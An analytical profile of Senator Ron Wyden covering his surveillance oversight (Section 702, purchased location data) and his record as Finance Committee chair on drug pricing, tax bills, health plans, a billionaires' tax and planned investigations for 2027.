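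Wyden surely meant his question to put pressure on Clapper, but that seems fair after Alexander had already misled the public on the same subject. Clapper's defenders say Wyden trapped him. Wyden knew the answer was classified, so a truthful yes would have revealed the programme and a refusal would have hinted at it. But Clapper's office had a day's notice, and he could have offered to answer in closed session, as officials often do, or corrected himself later in a classified letter.

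Some civil libertarians criticise Wyden for not describing the programme on the Senate floor, where he could have done so without risking prison. His defence is that a senator who oversees the agencies has to work within the rules. If he had broken them, he would probably have lost his seat on the committee, and agencies might have told its other members less. A senator who discloses secrets on his own judgement also sets a precedent for colleagues whose judgement may be worse. Still, the programme ran unchanged for two years after his 2011 speech, because a warning without details gave voters almost nothing to act on. His caution was defensible, but the reform did not happen until Snowden's leak forced it.

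### Buying location data

In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. Agencies can avoid the warrant by buying similar records from data brokers. Many apps send a phone's location to advertising companies along with its advertising ID, a code unique to that phone, and brokers collect and sell this data. The records usually don't include names, but if a phone is at the same house every night and the same office every weekday, its owner is easy to identify.

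Government lawyers argue that the ruling covers data that agencies force a company to hand over, but not data that anyone can buy. In a speech on 10 March 2026, published as *Wyden Calls on Senate to Reform Mass Surveillance*, Wyden said that immigration agencies, the Pentagon, the tax service and the Secret Service had bought Americans' location or browsing data. He added that AI makes the purchases more dangerous because it can examine everyone's records, whereas most people might once have gone unnoticed. That spring, FBI director Kash Patel admitted to the committee that the bureau buys location data, according to *Wyden Urges House Members to Reject Handing Donald Trump Unchecked Surveillance Authority*, from Wyden's office.

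Wyden's Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop agencies from buying data they would need a court order to demand. The House passed a version in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. He put a similar ban in his Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026. Opponents say it makes little sense to deny American investigators data that marketers and foreign governments can buy. The power to arrest people is a good reason to hold police to stricter rules than marketers, but the opponents are right that foreign buyers could still get the data.

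Those buyers had become a military problem by 2026. In April, US Central Command told Wyden's office it had received several reports of adversaries using commercial location data to target or watch American personnel in the Middle East. It also said the Pentagon had not yet disabled advertising IDs on the phones it issued, according to *Heinrich Reveals That Foreign Adversaries Are Using Commercial Location Data*, from Senator Martin Heinrich's office. In a letter on 28 May, Wyden, Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, and 12 other members of Congress pressed the Pentagon to act.

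By September the Army, Navy, Air Force and Special Operations Command had all told Wyden that they had disabled the IDs on their devices. He can't take credit for all of this. Satter (2026) reported in *US military turns off ad trackers on devices* that the Army told Reuters it had done so on phones since at least February, before Wyden's letter. The Navy gave no date. Wyden's questions very likely did prompt the Air Force's change. The Army confirmed its policy to him in writing on 8 July, and his staff asked Special Operations Command whether it did the same. The Air Force then told Wyden, in a reply that also referred to the Army's standards, that it had begun disabling IDs on Windows and Android devices on 23 July and finished four days later. That reply appears with the letter that Wyden and Harrigan (2026) sent to the Pentagon's inspector general. Brokers may still be able to track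 phones by other means, and soldiers also carry their own phones.

### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, let agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without a separate court order for each target. The surveillance court approved the general procedures once a year, and the agencies chose the targets, who had to be foreigners believed to be abroad. There were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). If a target in Lagos emailed a cousin in Ohio, the agency also got the cousin's replies, and the FBI needed no warrant to look up the cousin's name later in the messages it held.

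Wyden wants a warrant for that search, with exceptions for emergencies. Officials object that the agencies have already collected the messages lawfully, and that the FBI often searches before it has enough evidence for a warrant, sometimes to warn an American targeted by foreign hackers. The government also says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. That is a good argument for the collection but a weak one against requiring a warrant, which would not stop analysts from reading foreigners' messages.

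The FBI's searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The drop through 2024 suggests that tighter internal rules had some effect, and it weakens the argument that warrants would overwhelm the courts.

In April 2024 the House rejected a warrant requirement on a tied vote, 212 to 212. The Senate then renewed Section 702 for two years by 60 votes to 34, with Wyden against. The renewal required the FBI's deputy director to approve searches for politicians and journalists. Wyden thought this offered little protection because the president could give the job to a partisan. The renewal also widened the range of businesses that the government could order to help with surveillance. Wyden warned that this could include anyone who repaired a cable box or maintained a wifi router. The Biden administration promised to use the power narrowly but classified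 the details, so the public could not know how the government interpreted the new law. The promise also did not bind the next president.

Wyden says that another classified interpretation of Section 702 affects Americans' privacy, and that several administrations have refused his requests to release it. People without access to the classified material can't check this, but his 2011 warning proved accurate.

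On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court approved another year of collection in a classified ruling that, according to Wyden, also found serious violations of Americans' rights. On 30 April he asked the Senate to extend Section 702 for three weeks and to force the ruling's release. Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the committee, objected. Cotton cited President Trump's view that Section 702 had been vital to the raid on Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, and to the rescue of missing troops (Wyden, 2026). He accused Wyden of "distorting highly classified material in public" and warned of "consequences" (The Intercept, *Ron Wyden Is Pissing Off the NSA’s Biggest Backers*, 2026). Wyden still had some bargaining power, because a quick extension needed every senator's consent. He agreed to a 45-day extension after Cotton and Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, promised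 to ask the administration to release the ruling within 15 days, but the administration did not release it.

On 5 June seven Republicans joined Democrats in the Senate to defeat an extension of Section 702 (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). A House vote failed six days later, and Section 702 lapsed on 12 June. Wyden was the extension's most prominent opponent, but President Trump also contributed to its defeat. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Democratic support collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily.

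Collection continued because the court's March approval lasts until 17 March 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, agencies will generally need an order for each target and probable cause to believe the target is a foreign power or its agent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026).

The government missed the September deadline for releasing the ruling. According to *Senators* (2026), a VPNLab article that drew on *WIRED*'s reporting, the court had objected to search filters that let analysts retrieve Americans' messages without the required approvals or records. Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff of California gave the administration until 6 November to explain the delay, and EPIC has since sued for the ruling. Supporters of Section 702 in both parties wanted to restore it before the new Congress met in January, possibly through the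 annual defence bill, but negotiators had not settled that by 18 November. Wyden opposed any renewal without major reforms, and told Sledge he had never felt so close to winning them.

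## The Finance Committee and what its chair can do

Wyden has chaired the Finance Committee twice, though he has never set the Intelligence Committee's agenda. The Finance Committee covers taxes, tariffs, trade agreements, Social Security, cash welfare and the public health programmes, according to its *Jurisdiction*. Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid alone make up more than 40 percent of federal spending. The committee also examines the president's nominees for Treasury secretary, health secretary and trade representative. Some of Wyden's interests fall outside its jurisdiction. His Algorithmic Accountability Act, for example, went to the Commerce Committee. Because the Constitution requires tax bills to start in the House, even a strong Finance chair needs a partner there.

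Wyden first chaired the Energy and Natural Resources Committee, from 3 January 2013 to 12 February 2014. In 2013 the committee produced a law on helium, which hospitals need for scanners and factories for making computer chips. Much of the country's supply came from a federal reserve in Texas that was about to lose its authority to sell. The Senate voted 97 to 2 to keep the sales going and to use part of the proceeds for payments to counties with federal forests, many of them in Oregon.

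When President Obama made Max Baucus ambassador to China, Wyden gave up the chair of the Energy Committee and became chair of Finance on 12 February 2014. He lost the chair on 3 January 2015, after Republicans won the Senate, and regained it on 3 February 2021. Democrats had gained control that January, but the Senate was split 50–50 and the parties took two weeks to agree on how to organise it. His second term as chair ended on 3 January 2025.

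### What the chair controls

The committee's current rules, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), let the chair call meetings and hearings after consulting the ranking member. When the chair decides that members have debated an amendment enough, he can call a vote unless the committee votes to continue debate. He also hires most of the staff, who write the draft the committee works from. On Finance, that draft is usually a description in plain English, which lawyers later turn into a bill. Other senators can amend the chair's draft only if they find the votes.

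The chair can't send a bill to the Senate floor alone, since that takes a majority vote with most committee members present. To issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over records, the chair needs either the ranking member's agreement or a majority vote. Republicans have a 14–13 majority in the present Congress, according to Ballotpedia's *United States Senate Committee on Finance*. When they last held 54 Senate seats, in 2015, they took 14 of the committee's 26 places. A similar Democratic majority in 2027 would let Wyden issue subpoenas without Republican help, provided the Democrats stayed together.

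Federal tax law gives the chair the unusual power to request anyone's tax returns from the Treasury on his own. The Treasury must supply them, although the committee has to examine them in closed session. The chair of the House tax committee has the same power. Richard Neal of Massachusetts used it in 2019 to request Donald Trump's returns, and got them in November 2022 after more than three years in court.

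Many investigations don't require the power to force anyone to cooperate. In 2023 Wyden's staff called 120 mental-health providers listed in the directories of private Medicare plans and tried to book an appointment for an older relative with depression. They succeeded 18 percent of the time. Many numbers were wrong, and many providers were not taking patients or did not accept the plan. The Gray Panthers could have run the same test in 1975, but a Finance chair can also hold a hearing on the results and introduce a bill.

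### The Inflation Reduction Act

Reconciliation is a budget procedure that limits debate to 20 hours, so a bill can pass by a simple majority without the usual 60 votes to end debate. Each provision must change federal spending or revenue, and the change can't be merely incidental to some other purpose. Democrats had 50 senators in 2022 and Vice President Kamala Harris's tie-breaking vote. The Inflation Reduction Act passed 51 to 50 on 7 August, and the House approved it five days later by 220 to 207.

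The act lets Medicare negotiate the price of some drugs. Officials choose from the drugs Medicare spends the most on, excluding those with generic competitors and those that have been on the market for only a few years. They make an offer, which the manufacturer can counter. A company that refuses to take part must either pay a steep tax on its sales of the drug or withdraw all its products from Medicare and Medicaid, so manufacturers have little power to bargain. The first ten prices took effect in January 2026. A month's supply of the blood thinner Eliquis, which had a list price of $521, now costs Medicare plans $231. Medicare estimated that the ten prices would have saved it $6 billion, or 22 percent, if they had applied in 2023.

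Drug companies object that lower revenue will mean fewer new medicines. The Congressional Budget Office also expected a reduction, but a small one of about 13 drugs out of 1,300 over 30 years.

Wyden had worked on drug prices both as chair and in the minority. In 2014, as chair, he and Chuck Grassley began an inquiry into Sovaldi, a hepatitis C treatment that cost $84,000, and found that its maker had set the price to maximise revenue with little regard for how many patients could get it. In 2019, with Grassley as chair, the committee voted 19 to 9 for their bill to cap patients' yearly drug costs and make manufacturers repay Medicare when prices rose faster than inflation. Senate leaders never brought the bill to a vote of the full Senate. The 2022 act included both measures and set the cap at $2,000 from 2025. Wyden also set out the principles for Medicare's price negotiations in 2021,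 but Senator Kyrsten Sinema of Arizona, whose vote Democrats needed, narrowed the range of drugs they would cover.

Wyden's part in the clean-energy credits is clearer. For years he had proposed replacing more than 40 separate energy tax breaks with a few that rewarded low emissions, whatever the technology. The committee split 14–14 on his bill in May 2021. The Inflation Reduction Act adopted the bill's central idea for power plants opening in 2025 or later. Any new plant with no net greenhouse emissions could earn a tax credit of about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour for ten years if its builders paid local standard wages and trained apprentices. A wind farm that generated 300 million kilowatt-hours a year would get about $9 million for that year.

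Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, not Wyden, made the deal that passed the act, negotiating privately with Joe Manchin of West Virginia, the last Democrat to agree. They could reach agreement in weeks because Wyden's staff had most of the tax and health provisions ready.

In July 2025 Republicans used reconciliation to pass their own tax and spending law, again by 51 to 50. It ended the power credit for wind and solar projects that had not begun construction by 4 July 2026, unless they were running by the end of 2027. Nuclear, geothermal and battery projects kept the credit for longer. The law left Medicare's power to negotiate drug prices in place but exempted more drugs for rare diseases.

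### The 2024 tax bill

In January 2024 Wyden and Jason Smith, the Missouri Republican who chaired the House tax committee, announced a bill that gave each party something it wanted. Businesses would again be able to deduct the full cost of domestic research and new equipment immediately instead of over several years. Poorer families would get more from the child tax credit. Closing a pandemic-era credit for employers, which had attracted many fraudulent claims, would cover nearly all of the bill's cost of about $78 billion.

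The credit was worth up to $2,000 a child, but parents who owed little income tax received only part of it, calculated as 15 percent of their earnings above $2,500. A mother of two who earned $13,000 got $1,575, the same as if she had one child. The bill would have applied the formula to each child, giving her $3,150.

The House passed the bill on 31 January by 357 to 70. In the Senate, Mike Crapo of Idaho, the committee's senior Republican, objected to a clause that let parents use the previous year's earnings if those were higher. He argued that this would weaken the reason to work, because a parent with no earnings in one year could still claim the credit. Supporters replied that few people would leave a job for a year over a credit of that size, and that the clause would protect parents who lost their jobs. Wyden offered to drop the clause, but the offer did not win over enough Republicans.

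Crapo also wanted the committee to debate and amend the bill, which Wyden had never brought before it. Some Republicans preferred to wait until after the election, when they could write their own bill if they won. Grassley said in January that passing the bill beforehand could make President Biden look good. On 1 August a motion to take up the bill got 48 votes to 44, 12 short of the 60 it needed. Only three Republicans voted for it.

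Republicans benefited from waiting, because their 2025 law made the business deductions permanent and raised the maximum child credit to $2,200 without including the per-child formula. Wyden was probably wrong to bypass his own committee, since doing so gave Republicans a respectable reason to refuse. But a few days of amendments are unlikely to have changed the result, because Republicans expected a better bill within a year.

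### From private insurance to Medicare for All

In November 2003 the Senate voted 54 to 44 to add drug coverage to Medicare, and Wyden was one of 11 Democrats in favor. Private insurers would provide the coverage, and the law barred the government from interfering in their price negotiations with drug manufacturers. Wyden accepted this ban to get coverage for the many older people who had no drug insurance, but he soon tried to remove it. *Health Care*, from his office, lists several attempts with Olympia Snowe, a Maine Republican, in 2006 and 2007. In April 2007 a bill to lift the ban got 55 votes, five short of the 60 it needed, and the ban stayed largely intact until 2022.

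Wyden introduced the Healthy Americans Act in January 2007. It would have ended most employer health insurance. An employer that spent $12,000 on a worker's policy would have added that money to her wages, and she would have had to buy a private plan through a state agency. Insurers could not have refused her for being ill, and people on low incomes would have had help with premiums. Robert Bennett, a Utah Republican, was the main co-sponsor. In 2008 Congress's budget and tax analysts estimated that the plan would pay for itself by 2014, its first full year. But it would have required most working people to give up insurance they already had, and trade unions that had bargained for good coverage disliked it. The bill never reached a vote.

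Parts of Wyden's earlier health care proposal survived in the Affordable Care Act of 2010. He wrote a section that lets states try their own systems if those systems cover as many people at no greater federal cost. Another of his provisions would have let some workers use their employer's contribution to buy a plan elsewhere, but Congress repealed it in 2011 before it took effect.

That December he published a plan for Medicare with Paul Ryan, the Republican who chaired the House Budget Committee. From 2022, newly eligible people would have chosen between traditional Medicare and private plans that bid against it. If traditional Medicare had cost $900 a month in an area where private plans bid $800, $850 and $950, the government would have paid $850, the second-lowest bid, and anyone who preferred traditional Medicare would have paid the extra $50. Wyden and Ryan argued that competition would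 hold down costs. Many Democrats feared that healthier people would choose the private plans, leaving traditional Medicare with sicker patients and rising premiums. They were also angry that Wyden had made Ryan's approach to Medicare look bipartisan before an election. When Mitt Romney cited the plan in 2012, Wyden replied that it was a policy paper and that he had voted against Ryan's budget.

Wyden did not co-sponsor Bernie Sanders's Medicare for All bill in 2017, although Jeff Merkley did. By 9 October 2026, Wyden was calling for Medicare for All on social media, in a post that mentioned private Medicare plans leaving Oregon (reproduced on Votewiser's *Ron Wyden OR Democratic Senator*). A month later he told reporters that he supported replacing private insurers with a Medicare-like programme for everyone, but he did not commit to pursuing that change as chair, according to News From The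 States' *Incoming chair of US Senate panel will seek healthcare overhaul* (2026).

Wyden has wanted to cover everyone since at least 2007, but his method has changed a lot. In 2011 he argued that private plans could make Medicare cheaper, and he now wants to abolish most of them. He cites the high cost of the present system, which is a fair reason to change his mind, but the cost was high in 2011 too. His party's views have moved in the same direction, which must have made the change easier.

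### The Billionaires Income Tax

Wyden's position on taxing wealth has also shifted. Early in his Senate career he voted to abolish the estate tax, which applies to large inheritances, but in June 2006 he was among the 41 senators who blocked another attempt at repeal. As late as 2010, he and Judd Gregg, a New Hampshire Republican, proposed cutting the corporate tax rate from 35 to 24 percent in exchange for closing loopholes.

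The Billionaires Income Tax, which he first proposed in 2021, would apply to people with more than $1 billion in assets or more than $100 million in income for three years in a row. Suppose a woman owns shares worth $10 billion in January and $11 billion in December, and sells none. Today she owes no income tax on the gain. She can live on money borrowed against the shares, and if she keeps them until she dies, her heirs can sell them without paying income tax on any growth during her lifetime. Under Wyden's bill she would owe the ordinary top rate on investment gains, 23.8 percent, or $238 million. If the shares fell to $10.5 billion the next year, she could deduct the $500 million loss from the earlier gain and get back $119 million.

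Buildings and private companies are harder to value, so their owners would pay the tax only when they sold them, with an added charge for the delay. People newly subject to the tax would also owe it on gains from earlier years, but could spread that payment over five years. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that the tax would raise $557 billion over ten years.

Opponents say that a rise in share prices is not income until the owner sells, and that founders would have to sell parts of their companies to pay the tax. The first objection is also constitutional. The Sixteenth Amendment lets Congress tax "incomes" without dividing the tax among the states by population. If unsold gains aren't income, the tax would probably need that division, which would make it unworkable. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld a different tax without settling the question, but four of the nine justices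 indicated that a gain must be realised, usually through a sale, to count as income.

Wyden replies that nurses and firefighters pay tax out of every pay cheque while billionaires choose when to pay, and that the law already taxes traders each year on unsold futures contracts. The futures rule shows that the tax is practical for assets with a daily market price, but it is weaker as a constitutional precedent because traders settle gains and losses on those contracts in cash every day. The current Supreme Court might well strike the tax down.

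### Plans for 2027

Wyden told the Oregon press on 9 November that Democrats would move "immediately" to undo parts of the 2025 law, OPB reported. One is a requirement, starting nationally on 1 January, that some adults on Medicaid work or take part in similar activities. It applies to about 560,000 people in Oregon. He also wants to restore the larger subsidies that expired at the end of 2025 for people who buy their own insurance. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that extending them for ten years would cost $350 billion and insure 3.8 million more people.

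Wyden has not said how Democrats would pay for all this, though he has suggested higher taxes on the very rich. The Billionaires Income Tax could cover the subsidies, but it could not also cover a full reversal of the 2025 Medicaid cuts, which the Congressional Budget Office put at roughly $900 billion over ten years.

Wyden wants Congress to take back control of tariffs. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that Trump's emergency powers did not authorise his global tariffs. In July the administration announced new tariffs on more than 80 countries under another law, citing forced labour. In the Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden Statement on Trump’s Latest Tariff Tantrum* (2026), Wyden called this an attempt to revive the old tariffs. Two days earlier he had introduced the Congressional Trade Powers Reform Act. He told a committee hearing that it would require Congress to approve any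 tariff a president proposed (Wyden, 2026).

President Trump can veto any of these bills. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. With 54 Democrats, Wyden would need 13 Republican senators. Reconciliation would let a health or tax bill pass the Senate without 60 votes, but Trump could still veto it. Until Trump's term ends in January 2029, Wyden can expect to restore the subsidies, lift the work requirement or limit tariffs only if Trump agrees or many Republicans vote to override him. His best opportunity is probably to attach something modest to a bill that the president needs. Two Republicans who have sometimes opposed Trump, Bill Cassidy and Thom Tillis, are leaving the committee, according to National Journal's *A changing cast on Senate Finance could reshape the committee* (2026).

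The chair can also open investigations, which a president can't veto. In 2022 Wyden began examining the finances of Jeffrey Epstein, the sex offender who died in jail in 2019, by asking why the investor Leon Black had paid him so much for tax advice. The payments totaled $170 million. In 2024 the Biden administration let committee staff read more than a thousand pages of Treasury records and take notes, but not keep copies. The records included suspicious activity reports, which banks must file when a transaction may involve a crime. These reports don't establish guilt. The Trump administration refused to hand the records over, and Wyden, then in the minority, could not get the majority vote needed for a subpoena, according to OPB's *Oregon’s U.S. Sen. Wyden presses U.S. Treasury secretary* (2025).

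An August 2026 report by Wyden's staff, summarised in the Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden Releases New Report on Failure of Wall Street Banks* (2026), accuses senior bankers of delaying reports on Epstein to keep his business and that of the rich clients he brought. Wyden now plans to subpoena the banks. McNamara (2026) reported in *Oregon’s Wyden Plans to Subpoena Big Banks Over Epstein Ties* that JPMorgan Chase, which dropped Epstein in 2013 and later settled a lawsuit by his victims, regrets the association but denies helping him commit crimes.

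Subpoenas should work better against the banks than against the Treasury. Banks can't legally disclose suspicious activity reports, but they can supply the emails and transaction records behind them, and the Senate can ask a court to enforce a subpoena. The law that allows such lawsuits largely excludes federal officials acting in their official roles, and Trump's Justice Department is unlikely to prosecute a Treasury secretary for contempt. As chair, Wyden could also request Epstein's and Black's tax returns on his own authority. He held the chair for more than two years of the inquiry, so it is fair to ask why he didn't get further then.

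Wyden and Neal have also begun investigating the sale of advanced Nvidia AI chips to China. The administration approved the sales in return for a share of the money, which it collects through a tariff that it justifies on national security grounds. The two men call this an export tax, which the Constitution forbids, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden and Neal Begin to Investigate Administration Scheme*. Export controls normally belong to the Banking Committee, but Finance has a strong claim to investigate because the administration used a tariff. On 12 November Wyden and Neal told the Commerce Department to keep all its records of the decision. From January, Wyden can ask his committee to subpoena them.
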